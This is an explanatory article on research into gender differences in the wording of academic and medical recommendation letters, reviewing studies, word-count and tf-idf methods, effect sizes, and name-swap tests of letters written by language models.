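# Gender bias in recommendation letters and in the text datasets used to study automated writing

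## How recommendation letters are written and how their language is compared

In a recommendation letter, or reference letter, someone who knows an applicant assesses them for a post or a place. Universities, hospitals and some employers ask for these letters when they choose students, trainee doctors and staff. For more than twenty years researchers have collected such letters and compared those for women with those for men, at first by reading them and now mostly with software. They often find that the wording differs a little, but they disagree about how much it differs, whether the difference amounts to bias, and whether it keeps anyone from getting a job. More recently they have begun to study letters written by computer programs.

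### Who writes the letters and who reads them

At universities, a professor who taught the applicant or supervised their research usually writes the letter. For faculty jobs in medicine, heads of department normally write the letters, according to *Exploring the color of glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003), a study of such letters at an American medical school. Few writers have any training in writing recommendations, and the instructions they get are often vague, according to *Decoding the Reference Letter* (Mieso, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Trix and Psenka expected a proper letter to show how the writer knows the applicant and how firmly they back them, and to describe and evaluate specific parts of the applicant's record.

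The readers are mostly colleagues of the writers, and they are short of time. Barron, Bezanson and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics*, describe American PhD admissions from the viewpoints of both letter writers and readers. A program may get hundreds of applications, each with three letters, for fewer than 20 offers, so a handful of professors can have more than 1,000 letters to read. They skim for warning signs, strong words from a scientist they trust, and some account of what the student did on a project.

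Almost every letter is favorable. Applicants choose whom to ask, and a professor with nothing good to say can decline. Trix and Psenka suggest that fear of lawsuits may also contribute, and they report that letter writers in medicine increasingly leave out praise where they might once have stated a fault. Barron and colleagues complain of "letter inflation", in which "every student walks on water".

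Readers adjust to this by paying attention to small details. In *Attitudes towards and impact of letters of recommendation for anesthesiology residency applicants*, a 2021 survey of people who run residencies (specialist training programs for doctors), respondents treated a bare "I recommend", with no adverb, as a red flag. Trix and Psenka showed some of their letters to physicians. One physician noticed that the closing paragraph of a letter the researchers had rated highly implied that the candidate was good enough for the hospital in question but not for the writer's own.

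A slight difference in praise may mean a lot. It may also mean nothing, because the conventions are unwritten and a writer who leaves out an adverb may just write plainly. Barron and colleagues cite an old finding from psychology that two letters by one person about different applicants agree more than two letters by different people about the same applicant. In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018) report something similar for 624 letters to a psychology department. Only 14 percent of the variation in how much doubt a letter raised was between applicants, and the rest was between letters for the same applicant.

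### The word categories

Researchers sort the language of letters into a few categories, most of which come from the first studies of faculty letters. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Category | What the language does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic language | Presents a person as assertive, leading and initiating | "She is a confident leader who starts projects on her own." |
| Communal language | Presents a person as warm, helpful and cooperative | "He is kind to new colleagues and always glad to help." |
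| Ability words | Credit talent or intellect | "She is a brilliant and creative chemist." |
| Grindstone words | Credit effort | "He is hardworking and diligent." |
| Standout words | Rank the applicant very high | "She is an excellent candidate, the top student in her year." |
| Doubt raiser | Weakens the letter through faint praise, hedging, irrelevance or criticism | "He may well turn out to be an adequate teacher." |

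Only doubt raisers openly count against an applicant. Praise for kindness or diligence is favorable, but it may displace other information. Trix and Psenka, discussing older work on college recommendations, argue that a string of terms like "polite" and "friendly" takes up space where a reader expects to learn about the applicant's academic work.

The agentic and communal categories come from psychology and rest on social role theory, which holds that people form their ideas of what men and women are like from the roles they see them fill. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (2022) traces the pair to the psychologist David Bakan and notes that neither term has a universally accepted definition. Two studies that report on "communal language" may therefore count different words.

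### Coding by hand and counting by machine

The older way to measure language is human coding, in which people read each letter and record what they find according to written definitions. Human readers can recognize a backhanded compliment, which is hard to capture in a word list, but their expectations can also influence what they find. Madera and colleagues make this criticism of Trix and Psenka, who coded the letters themselves, knew each applicant's gender, and were looking for gender differences.

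Madera and colleagues first removed everything in the letters that revealed the gender of the applicant or writer. Three trained coders who did not know the purpose of the study then rated each letter on nine-point scales for criticism, hedging, faint praise and irrelevant information, and counted the instances of each. Agreement between coders was high for such subtle material, at 0.86 for a single coder on an index where 1 means perfect agreement. But coding letters by hand is slow, and few teams could do it for thousands of them.

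The alternative is to have software count the words in each letter that appear in a word dictionary, a list of words assigned to a category. Many of the studies use a program called LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program compares every word of a text with its lists and reports the matches as a percentage of all words, so a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0 percent. LIWC-22 comes with over 100 dictionaries, and researchers can add their own, for instance one for grindstone words. The lists overlap, so in the 2015 version the word "cried" raises five scores.

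Counting words is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it ignores context. For example, an invented letter might read: "As my research assistant, Maria spent two years caring for patients and ran the trial alone when I fell ill. Few students could do that." Most people would read this as praise for independence. If the communal dictionary contains "caring" and "assist*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, and the agentic dictionary contains "confident", "assertive", "ambitious" and "independent", the program finds two communal words among 25, a score of 8 percent, and no agentic words. But "assistant" is part of a job title here, and "caring for patients" describes clinical work. The program also misses the one agentic thing in the letter, that Maria ran the trial alone, because none of those words is on the agentic list.

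Negation also causes errors in word counts. In one letter that Madera and colleagues collected, the writer called a woman "not the brightest, the most creative, the most independent" of her peers. A simple count would record three words of praise. A list of standout words that includes "*est" to match "finest" and "brightest" will also match "interest", "honest" and "test".

LIWC's developers call it "a relatively crude instrument". They argue that a person who really is angry will use several angry words, so one misread phrase such as "mad about her" hardly matters. This argument holds better for long texts than for short ones such as recommendation letters, which averaged 246 words in Trix and Psenka's archive and 722 in Madera and colleagues'. One word in a 250-word letter changes a score by 0.4 percentage points, so researchers compare averages over hundreds of letters and draw no conclusions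 from a single letter.

Averaging removes errors that affect both groups equally, but not errors that affect one group more. If more of the women in an archive had worked as research assistants or in children's medicine, their communal scores would rise even if no writer had described a woman as warm. Refinements of the method have the same weakness. For example, *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) weights each word by how much it stands out in one letter compared with the whole archive, a measure called tf-idf, but still starts from word lists.

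### How large a difference is

Suppose that ability words make up 3.0 percent of the average letter for a man and 2.8 percent of the average letter for a woman, and that individual letters scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The effect size, written d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (3.0 − 2.8) / 2 = 0.1

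This is a very small effect by a common convention that counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. It amounts to half a word in a 250-word letter. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's letter would have a larger share of ability words than a randomly chosen woman's about 53% of the time.

Researchers usually call a gap between letters for men and women statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed if letters for men and women did not differ. It depends heavily on the number of letters. With 100 letters for each sex, the gap in the example has an effect size of 0.1 and a p-value of about 0.48, which is not significant. With 2,000 for each sex, the effect size is the same but the p-value is about 0.002.

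Lin, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants*, ran LIWC on 1,318 letters for 440 applicants. They found significant differences between letters for men and women on four measures, including "leisure" words and "feel" words. Dividing each difference by the standard deviations they report gives effect sizes of only 0.11 to 0.13. They also tested all of LIWC's nearly 90 measures. At a threshold of 0.05, that many tests should yield four or five significant results even if letters for men and women do not differ, so the four they found are weak evidence of a difference.

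A result that is not significant, on the other hand, does not prove that no gap exists, because a study with a few hundred letters can easily miss a difference of the size usually found in this field. In an archive of almost 9,000 letters for economists, Hochleitner and colleagues found that women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter that stressed ability. When they drew random samples of around 500 letters from the same archive, the estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gap.

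### Why the wording might differ

Even a difference that is certainly there can have several causes.

Letters for men and women may differ because the applicants differ. If the men in an archive had published more and the women had taught more, accurate letters would describe them differently. Researchers therefore control for whatever they can measure. Madera and colleagues controlled for the number of publications, honors and courses taught, among other things, and letters for women still raised more doubts. But a CV does not record everything a supervisor sees over five years in a laboratory, so this method cannot fully rule out differences between the applicants. A stronger test is to give every writer the same made-up candidate and change only the name.

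A letter writer may also apply a stereotype about women or men in general to the applicant. Trix and Psenka use the concept of gender schemas, which are largely unconscious assumptions about how the sexes differ. These assumptions need not be hostile, and women can hold them too. In the letters that Madera and colleagues studied, female writers raised doubts about female applicants as readily as male writers did.

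A writer may also choose the words that seem most likely to help the candidate. A professor who thinks that committees dislike women who seem brilliant and confident might deliberately stress a woman's diligence. Writers can be wrong about what readers prefer. Researchers can test this by asking writers which letter they think would succeed and asking recruiters which letter they prefer. Hochleitner and colleagues did this and found that the tactical explanation is hard to separate from the stereotype. Writers with uninformed or stereotyped views about gender were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that praise for ability helps men more than women.

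How well the word "bias" fits depends on the cause of the difference. If the difference follows from the applicants' records, the writer is describing them. If it comes from a stereotype, it is bias in the ordinary sense. The well-meant tactic lies somewhere in between, since the writer treats women differently to help them but may harm them by misjudging the committee.

### Language models as writers and readers

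A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to generate or classify text. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. People use language models both to write recommendation letters and to analyze them. In 2024, Barron and colleagues had already heard many reports of professors using them to write letters, and *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) examines letters written this way for gender bias. *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation* (2024) describes a tool built on ChatGPT that scores residency letters sentence by sentence against a fixed scheme. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), the researchers edited letters to hide the applicant's gender and then had models predict it, which the models did better than chance.

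Programs that write letters are easier to test than professors because researchers can make the same request twice and change only the applicant's name or gender, which is called a name swap. Other differences between applicants then can't explain differences between the letters. The same request can still produce different text each time, so researchers need many pairs of letters to estimate an effect size.

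## The first studies of letters for medical, chemistry and geoscience posts

### Letters for people a medical school had hired

A member of the hiring committee at a large American medical school asked Trix and Psenka, both anthropologists at Wayne State University, whether the school's letters for women differed systematically from those for men. The school gave them all the letters for everyone it had hired to its faculty between 1992 and 1995, a total of 312 letters for 103 positions. Of these, 89 were for women, 222 for men and one for a couple. For legal reasons, the school withheld letters for rejected applicants. Most of the jobs were assistant professorships, spread over 37 specialties. Men wrote 85 percent of the letters, and 96 percent of the people they were addressed to were men.

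Trix and Psenka began with features older studies had examined, such as length, the names writers used for applicants and negative remarks, and revised these categories as they read. They widened negative remarks into a category called doubt raisers, which also included irrelevancies such as "She is quite close to my wife". They also created a category, "letters of minimal assurance", for letters that lacked at least one of the features they expected, such as specifics about the applicant's record. One such letter described a doctor as "knowledgeable, pleasant, and easy to get along with" and gave no detail about her work.

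Fifteen percent of the letters for women were letters of minimal assurance, compared with 6 percent of the letters for men. Doubt raisers appeared in 24 percent of the letters for women and 12 percent of those for men. Trix and Psenka report p-values only for these two comparisons, 0.021 and 0.01 respectively. The counts are small, at about 13 and 21 of the 89 letters for women.

Letters for women averaged 227 words, and letters for men averaged 253. The difference came from very long and very short letters, since medium-length letters were about equally common for both. Eight percent of letters for men ran over 50 lines, compared with 2 percent for women, while 10 percent of letters for women had 10 lines or fewer, compared with 6 percent for men.

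Grindstone words appeared in 34 percent of the letters for women and 23 percent of those for men. Trix and Psenka give no p-value for this difference, but a standard test on their percentages puts it at about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. At least one standout word appeared in 63 percent of the women's letters and 58 percent of the men's. Among letters with any standout words, the men's averaged 2.0 and the women's 1.5. This gap shrinks after adjusting for length, to roughly 0.46 standout words per 100 words for men and 0.42 for women across all letters.

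The word "research" followed the same pattern. About half the letters for each sex mentioned it, but among those letters, 62 percent of the men's used it more than once, compared with 35 percent of the women's. Trix and Psenka also found that the most common phrases after "her" concerned training, teaching and the application itself, while those after "his" concerned research, skills and career. The school may have hired more men into research posts, which could explain part of these differences, but Trix and Psenka could not reliably tell research posts from clinical ones.

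The archive contains only letters for people who were hired, so it can't show whether wording kept anyone from being hired. The longest letter for a woman described her illness in detail and mentioned "turmoil" in her personal life, and the school still hired her.

The selection can also distort the comparison between men and women. Suppose that each applicant has one letter, that one in five letters has a doubt raiser for both sexes, and that the committee ignores doubt raisers about women but halves a man's chances of being hired when his letter has one. Among the people hired, 20 percent of the women and 11 percent of the men would then have a doubt raiser in their letter, even though the writers had treated both sexes the same. If the committee was stricter about doubt raisers in women's letters, the gap among all applicants would be wider than the gap among those hired. Trix and Psenka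 raise a related possibility, that the school chose women who did not threaten its mostly male gatekeepers. Without the rejected applicants' letters, nobody can tell whether selection widened or narrowed the gap.

### The same kinds of words in letters for chemists

In *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation*, Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007) used text-analysis software to study 886 letters for 277 applicants for a chemistry or biochemistry faculty post at a large American research university. The study covered a full set of applicants, including those who did not get the job. Only 42 of them were women.

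They compiled five dictionaries of words to count in the letters: standout, ability, grindstone, teaching and research words. Only standout words differed significantly by sex, and they were more common in letters for men. In their discussion, which the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, they concluded that the letters for women were just as positive as those for men and put as much weight on ability, achievement and research. The women's letters also didn't overemphasize teaching and hard work or use significantly more tentative language. The men and women had similar qualifications by the objective criteria the researchers checked.

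With so few women, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there was no difference. If each applicant counts once, a comparison of 42 women with 235 men reaches the 0.05 threshold only when the measured effect size is about 0.33 or more. A study of this size would detect a true effect size of 0.2 a little over a fifth of the time.

The small sample also weakens the one positive result. In a study this small, a gap has to look fairly large to reach statistical significance, so significant gaps tend to be overestimates. Five independent tests would also produce at least one significant result about 23 percent of the time even if the letters for men and women did not differ. In favor of the finding, Trix and Psenka had already reported that men's letters repeated standout words more, so Schmader and colleagues were testing an idea that came from other data.

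Schmader and colleagues also found that letters with more standout words had more ability words and fewer grindstone words. This pattern comes from men's and women's letters combined, but it is easy to mistake for a difference between the sexes. They tested for differences between men's and women's letters in ability, research, teaching and grindstone words and found none. ASA IDEA's *Recommendation Letters*, an advice page for astronomers, nevertheless says that men's letters have more ability and research words and women's more teaching and grindstone words, and it cites their chemistry study as an example.

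A commenter on Blattman's blog suggested another explanation for the gender gaps in wording. In the commenter's experience, Asian letter writers use more grindstone words, and women are a larger share of science students from East Asia than of those from Europe or North America. If that is right, a difference between countries could be mistaken for a difference between the sexes.

### Graded letters in geoscience

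Dutt, Pfaff and colleagues (2016) could check for this in *Gender differences in recommendation letters for postdoctoral fellowships in geoscience* because their letters came from 54 countries. They had 1,224 letters for 137 women and 315 men who applied for fellowships at a university in the northeastern United States between 2007 and 2012. The university accepted 3.8 percent of applicants.

The researchers graded each letter as a whole instead of counting categories of words. They took sample comments from about 100 of the letters and asked 18 senior scientists, who had served on selection committees there, to sort them into "excellent", "good" and "doubtful". They used the answers to write a coding manual. An excellent letter presented the applicant as a potential leader in science or as superior to other students. A good letter gave clear praise but did not rank the applicant above others,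 and a doubtful one raised questions about the applicant's caliber. An assistant blacked out names, pronouns and other identifying details, and then the lead researcher graded all 1,224 letters. Another person also graded 150 of them. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grade | Letters for women | Letters for men |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 53 (15%) | 203 (24%) |
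| Good | 302 (83%) | 635 (73%) |
| Doubtful | 7 (2%) | 24 (3%) |

Dutt and colleagues write in their abstract that women were "only half as likely" as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one. That phrase describes an odds ratio. Women received 53 excellent letters and 302 good ones, which gives odds of about 0.18. Men received 203 and 635, which gives odds of about 0.32, so the ratio is roughly 0.55. After they adjusted for the writer's gender and region and the length of the letter, the ratio was 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.78. As proportions, 15 percent of the letters for women were excellent, compared with 24 percent of those for men, so the rate for women was a little over 60 percent of the rate for men. The gap is still large, and it is the firmest of the differences in these three studies.

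Letter length varied widely by region, but tone hardly did. Letters from the Americas averaged 561 words, those from Europe, Australia and New Zealand 345, and those from South Asia 275. Longer letters were much more likely to be excellent, but after accounting for length, no region's writers produced significantly more excellent letters than those in the Americas. Women's and men's letters both averaged 457 words, so length can't explain the gap in tone. These results also partly address the concern about countries, at least for overall grades.

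Dutt and colleagues found no significant difference in tone between letters written by men and by women, and no evidence that the gap between male and female applicants depended on the writer's gender. But women wrote only 148 of the letters, and just 67 of those were for women, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference in that gap in either direction.

The main weakness is that Dutt and colleagues had no information on the applicants' qualifications. They argue that with letters from all over the world, it is highly unlikely that only the women were weaker. This is not very convincing, because people choose whether to apply, and the men and women who apply could differ in similar ways everywhere. The grading makes the problem worse because references to publications, conference talks and awards were among the signs of an excellent letter. An accurate letter for a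 man with more publications could therefore get a better grade. The lead researcher may also have guessed some applicants' gender from the remaining wording.

Other readers have treated the grades as word counts. Adamczyk (2016) reported the study under the headline *In Letters of Recommendation, Male Scientists Are Called 'Brilliant'*, which went on to say women are called "productive". Both words come from sample phrases in the coding scheme. Dutt and colleagues did not count how often either word appeared for men or women, and left the analysis of specific words to future research.

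### Where the results match

| Feature | Trix and Psenka (medicine) | Schmader and colleagues (chemistry) | Dutt and colleagues (geoscience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest praise | Standout words in 63% of women's letters and 58% of men's, but more repetition in men's | More standout words for men | "Excellent" grade for 15% of women's letters and 24% of men's |
| Grindstone words | 34% of women's letters, 23% of men's | No significant difference | Not counted |
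| Doubt | Doubt raisers in 24% of women's letters, 12% of men's | No significant difference in tentative language | "Doubtful" grade for 2% of women's letters, 3% of men's |
| Average length in words | Women 227, men 253 | Women 604, men 555 | 457 for both |

The lengths for the chemistry letters come from a review of earlier work in *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2021).

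Only the row on strongest praise shows a gap in the same direction in all three studies. But the studies measure it differently, and in the medical letters the gap is slight when counted per word. The claim that women get shorter letters is based only on the medical letters.

The results on doubt conflict less than they seem to. Word counts identify tentative language by words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", but a doubt raiser can be a sentence without any hedge, like the one about the writer's wife. The geoscience study graded a letter "doubtful" only if the whole letter was negative or unconvincing, and a good or even excellent letter could contain doubtful comments. So neither of the later studies really tested the finding on doubt raisers. Madera and colleagues did test it in psychology, and their result agreed with Trix and Psenka's.

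The disagreement on grindstone words is harder to explain. It may come from the difference between medicine and chemistry, the absence of rejected applicants from one archive, or the small number of women in both.

### From reading to word lists

Trix and Psenka's medical study listed six standout adjectives: "excellent", "superb", "outstanding", "unique", "exceptional" and "unparalleled". In the appendix to their chemistry paper, Schmader and colleagues used these as the first six entries in a standout dictionary of 17. They also expanded the medical study's eight grindstone adjectives to 20 entries, and turned its contrast between "her teaching" and "his research" into separate dictionaries for teaching and research.

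Some entries in the longer lists match phrases they shouldn't. The grindstone dictionary has "work*", so "her work on enzymes" counts as praise for effort. The ability dictionary has "natural*", which would count "natural products", a standard branch of chemistry, as praise for talent. The teaching list has "course*", which matches "of course". Other entries are too narrow. As printed, "dedicate" has no asterisk, so it misses "dedicated", the word on Trix and Psenka's list.

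Trix and Psenka reported significance tests for only two differences, in doubt raisers and in letters of minimal assurance. Neither became a software dictionary, because software can't count a missing description or an irrelevant remark about someone's wife. Software users instead use the grindstone and standout lists, which were easy to count but came from comparisons with weaker support.

Later researchers applied the lists in other fields. *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative*, a study of letters for emergency medicine, used 16 word categories selected on the basis of earlier research on letters. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* built its library of terms from prior publications. In 2025, Hochleitner and colleagues were still sorting letters for economists into "ability" and "grindstone" letters.

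The same word may mean different things to a surgeon and a physicist. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2022) applied the published word lists to 2,206 letters for jobs in particle physics, psychology and sociology. Earlier papers had put several grindstone words in different categories, and the older lists lacked phrases that physicists use as high praise, such as "the top 5%", so they had to add them. Grindstone words made up about 1.3 percent of the physics letters and 1.0 percent of the social science letters. The 2021 version of the paper suggests that physicists, who work in large collaborations, may mean such words as a compliment. In the chemistry letters, those with more standout words had noticeably fewer grindstone words, but in Bernstein and colleagues' letters the correlation was only −0.04.

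Using the borrowed word lists, the researchers found no sign that letter writers in physics or social science described men as more standout or more agentic, or women as more communal. The agentic and communal lists came from a 2009 study of psychology letters by Madera and colleagues, who had found differences on both. The physics sample had only 39 women, so it has the same weakness as the chemistry study. The social science sample had 222 women and 163 men, so the study would probably have detected a sizable gap.

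Meanwhile, people were turning the word lists into writing advice. The workshop slides *Gender bias in cover letters (CL) / letters of recommendation (LoR)* (Hoffman, 2018) present bias in favor of men as "well documented" and show the first page of the chemistry paper as evidence, though that paper's abstract reports more similarities than differences. Participants pasted their own sentences into an online checker that flags gendered words. The slides advise them to avoid grindstone words if possible and to replace "I worked very hard and carefully" with "I performed insightful research". This may be harmless, or even good style advice. At that point, the evidence that grindstone words distinguish women's letters from men's was a borderline result from one medical school, which the chemistry study had failed to replicate.

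### Did the researchers find what they went looking for?

Trix and Psenka chose some of the words for their medical study after reading the letters. They drew up the grindstone list while studying the letters for women, then reported that the words on it were more common in letters for women. They listed "successful" and "compassionate" because the use of these words differed between the sexes. Words chosen this way tend to show a gap in the letters they came from, even if there is none anywhere else. Critics of word lists raise partly the reverse objection, that researchers limit what they can find by choosing the words in advance.

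Their treatment of standout words has a similar flaw. They first counted the letters that contained at least one such word and found slightly more among the women's. They felt the men's letters still read as stronger, so they counted repetitions and found a difference in the men's favor. Their impression may have been right, but researchers who keep changing the measure until it agrees with their impression will usually find one that does.

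All of this is acceptable in exploratory work, and Trix and Psenka present their methods as their main contribution. The solution is to settle the word list first and then test it on new letters, which is roughly what Schmader and colleagues did. The standout finding held up in that test, but the grindstone finding did not. Dutt and colleagues instead asked people who had sat on selection committees which comments they considered excellent. This bases the categories on readers' judgments but gives no information about particular words.

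A fixed list can hide a difference as well as create one. If writers more often call men "innovative" and women "creative", a dictionary that contains both words will show no gap. Lists also leave out most of what letter writers say. In the physics and social science letters, Bernstein and colleagues found that over 75 percent of the words in the basic vocabulary belonged to none of the categories, so they also searched the letters for gendered words without starting from a list.

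## Twelve thousand letters for economics jobs, from collection to results

Economists have studied letters in their own field on a much larger scale, and they too have looked for gendered words both with and without a word list. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, analyzed 11,846 letters for 3,721 people, 1,082 of them women (29 percent), who applied for entry-level posts at one British economics department between 2017 and 2021. A sample this large can reveal gaps that the chemistry study, with its 42 women, would usually have missed.

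### Access to confidential letters

Junior economists apply for jobs in an unusually uniform way. Universities post their openings in late fall. Each candidate assembles one package of papers, a CV and recommendation letters, and sends it to nearly every employer through a central online platform. Recommenders don't tailor their letters to particular employers, so the letters are easy to compare.

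Writers expect these letters to stay private, and researchers need permission from whoever holds them. Eberhardt and colleagues got the files from the hiring institution. The ethics committee of the School of Economics at the University of Nottingham approved use of the data in March 2020, and in April the university signed an agreement with the platform that had collected the applications. The working-paper version (Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, 2022) identifies the platform as EconJobMarket.

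The *Economic Journal* exempted the researchers from publishing their data. It got temporary access to the letters, ran the researchers' code on them and checked that it reproduced the results. The code is public, so anyone with another archive of letters can repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't read the original letters to check, for instance, how often "hardworking" described the candidate rather than someone else.

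The researchers took candidates' gender from the platform and searched online for those who had not stated it. For the letter writers, they used software that guesses gender from a first name and gives a probability for each guess. They looked up the 284 writers for whom that probability was below 0.75. Some of the accepted guesses will still be wrong, which makes comparisons between male and female writers less reliable but doesn't affect comparisons between male and female candidates.

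The researchers also collected data by hand, including each candidate's publications, year of graduation and first job. This let them compare men and women with similar records, which Dutt and colleagues could not do in their geoscience study.

### What the cleaning throws away

The average letter had 1,089 words, most of them about the candidate's research. Writers usually sum up the candidate and suggest suitable employers in the closing paragraph, so Eberhardt and colleagues based most of their analysis on the end of each letter. They reduced the text in several steps before counting.

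| Step | What the researchers did | What this discards |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting out the end | Found the first closing phrase, such as "Yours sincerely", and kept the 200 words before it | Over four-fifths of the average letter, plus signatures and addresses |
| Punctuation | Removed it and separated the words | Sentence boundaries and quotation marks |
| Stop words | Removed very common function words, such as articles and pronouns | "She" and "he"; standard lists also include "not" and "but" |
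| Stemming | Cut words down to a root, so that "published", "publishing" and "publishes" all become "publish" | The difference between finished work and work under way |
| Common terms | Dropped terms that occur in more than 70 percent of letters | Stock phrases that nearly every writer uses |
| Rare terms | Dropped terms that occur in less than 1 percent of letters | Most names, and unusual praise or criticism |

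About 89 percent of the letters had a recognizable closing phrase. For the others, the researchers kept the last 200 words, which may include an address. Their findings held up when they used 150 words, 250 words or the whole letter instead.

The other steps are standard in this kind of work, but they make errors from negation impossible to correct later. For example, a standard list of stop words removes the "not" from the invented sentence "She is not as creative as her peers, but she is diligent", which becomes "creativ peer dilig".

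The rule for rare terms removes any word found in fewer than about 118 letters, so it would probably remove a remark like the one about the writer's wife in the medical letters.

By the end, the 11,846 closing passages contained about 852,000 terms, or 72 per letter out of the original 200 words.

### Weighting words with tf-idf

A plain count treats every word on a list alike. Eberhardt and colleagues instead used tf-idf, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives more weight to a word that few other letters contain:

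tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log[(1 + D) / (1 + df(t))]

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in letter d, D is the number of letters, and df(t) is the number of letters that contain the term. A term found in every letter gets a weight of log(1), which is zero.

Suppose a letter ends with "Maria is a diligent and creative economist. She was the most diligent student in her year, and I recommend her." Removing the punctuation and stop words and stemming the rest leaves "maria dilig creativ econom dilig student year recommend". Suppose also that "econom" and "recommend" are too common to keep and "maria" is too rare. The calculation below uses invented figures for how many of the 11,846 letters contain each remaining term.

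| Term | Times in this letter | Letters containing it | Weight | tf-idf | Scaled tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dilig | 2 | 592 | 2.99 | 5.99 | 0.94 |
| creativ | 1 | 2,369 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.25 |
| year | 1 | 3,554 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| student | 1 | 5,923 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The last column corrects for length. The software squares the tf-idf values, adds them up, takes the square root (6.36 here) and divides each tf-idf value by that root. A category's score is the sum of the scaled values of its words, so this letter scores 0.94 for grindstone words and 0.25 for ability words. Real scores are far lower because a real closing passage has about 72 terms, and most of them aren't on any list.

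The weighting gives rarer words higher scores, whether or not they express stronger praise. In this example, one "diligent" counts for nearly twice as much as one "creative", only because fewer writers use it.

### Finding gendered words without a list

Before using any word lists, the researchers had software search for the words that best predict whether a letter is about a woman. They used LASSO, a form of regression, which is a method for estimating how an outcome changes with several other quantities at once. Ordinary regression would give each of the 1,425 stems in the vocabulary its own coefficient, and many of those coefficients would reflect chance. LASSO chooses the coefficients β that minimize

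(1/2D) Σ (y − x·β)² + λ Σ ω|β|

The first part measures the prediction error, summed over all the letters. Here y is 1 for female candidates and 0 for male candidates, and x holds the tf-idf values of the letter's terms. The second part is a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients. If a word improves the prediction only slightly, including it would raise the penalty more than it would reduce the error, so its coefficient becomes exactly zero. The researchers set the penalty's strength, λ and ω, with standard tuning procedures, and 289 stems kept nonzero coefficients.

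Many of the remaining words are research topics. "Health" and "environment" pointed to female candidates, and "theory" and "finance" to male ones. Others describe people. Writers more often used "determined", "hardworking", "nice" and "pleasant" for women and "creative" and "thinker" for men. They also more often called women young or shy.

The researchers report a predictive accuracy score of 0.739, which means that if you pick one woman's letter and one man's letter at random, the program rates the woman's as more likely to be about a woman 74 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Research topics account for some of this accuracy, so the score doesn't measure how stereotyped the praise is.

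LASSO identified grindstone words as more common in letters for women without using a predefined list, so the choice of words in the older dictionaries can't have created this gap. The result doesn't explain why writers use these words more for women.

### Six dictionaries and a survey of economists

For their main results, Eberhardt and colleagues used six word dictionaries. Five followed the chemistry study's categories, though the researchers widened teaching to include good citizenship, with entries such as "friendly" and "excellent colleague". They added a sixth, recruitment, for phrases such as "top department" and "tenure track" that economists use to predict where a candidate will be hired.

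They then tested whether other economists would sort the words the same way. In spring 2021 they wrote to 1,205 academics in British economics departments, and 195 took part. Each sorted 20 expressions into categories, and the researchers report broad agreement with their own sorting. The lists contain 590 expressions, according to the working paper, so each expression received fewer than seven judgments on average. Because participants saw the words without the letters around them, the survey supports the claim that "diligent" is a grindstone word, but it can't show whom the word described in a given letter or whether the writer meant it as faint praise.

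### The size of the gap

The table compares the average scores of the 3,360 letters for women and the 8,486 letters for men. The last two columns give the gap as an effect size, in standard deviations, and a plus sign means that women's letters scored higher.

| Category | Women | Men | Raw gap | Gap with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grindstone | 0.080 | 0.073 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Teaching and citizenship | 0.376 | 0.365 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
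| Ability | 0.255 | 0.258 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Standout | 0.347 | 0.350 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Recruitment | 0.330 | 0.340 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Research | 0.896 | 0.921 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

For grindstone words, the gap of 0.007 divided by the standard deviation of 0.101 gives an effect size (d) of about 0.07, roughly a third of the size researchers usually call small. The p-value is still 0.001 because the archive is so large. Ability and standout words show practically no raw gap, with p-values above 0.5.

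If "diligent" has a weight of 3 and the other 71 terms in a closing passage have a weight of about 2 each, one "diligent" adds about 0.18 to the grindstone score. A gap of 0.007 would then amount to roughly one extra "diligent" in every 25 letters for women.

The controls cover the candidate's ethnicity, field, publications, years since the PhD and university rank; the letter's length and year; and the writer's gender, university rank and number of letters in the archive. With all these controls, only the gaps in grindstone and research words are statistically significant. The gap in research words is hard to interpret because many of them are topics, such as "game theory", that don't indicate quality. It also came entirely from male writers, and female writers used more research words for women than for men.

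Eberhardt and colleagues write in their abstract that women are "at times" less likely to be praised for ability, which refers to parts of the archive. For example, letters for women had clearly fewer ability words than letters for men among theorists, but more among people one to three years past the PhD. With this many subgroups, some gaps in both directions will appear by chance, so the evidence on ability is much weaker than the evidence on grindstone words.

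The researchers also searched for over 1,000 phrases that signal where a candidate belongs, such as "a star candidate" or "apart from the very best". About 24 percent of letters had at least one positive signal. Letters for women were 3 percentage points less likely than letters for men to have one, and no more likely to have a negative one. The gap in positive signals is about 0.07 standard deviations, similar to the gap in grindstone words.

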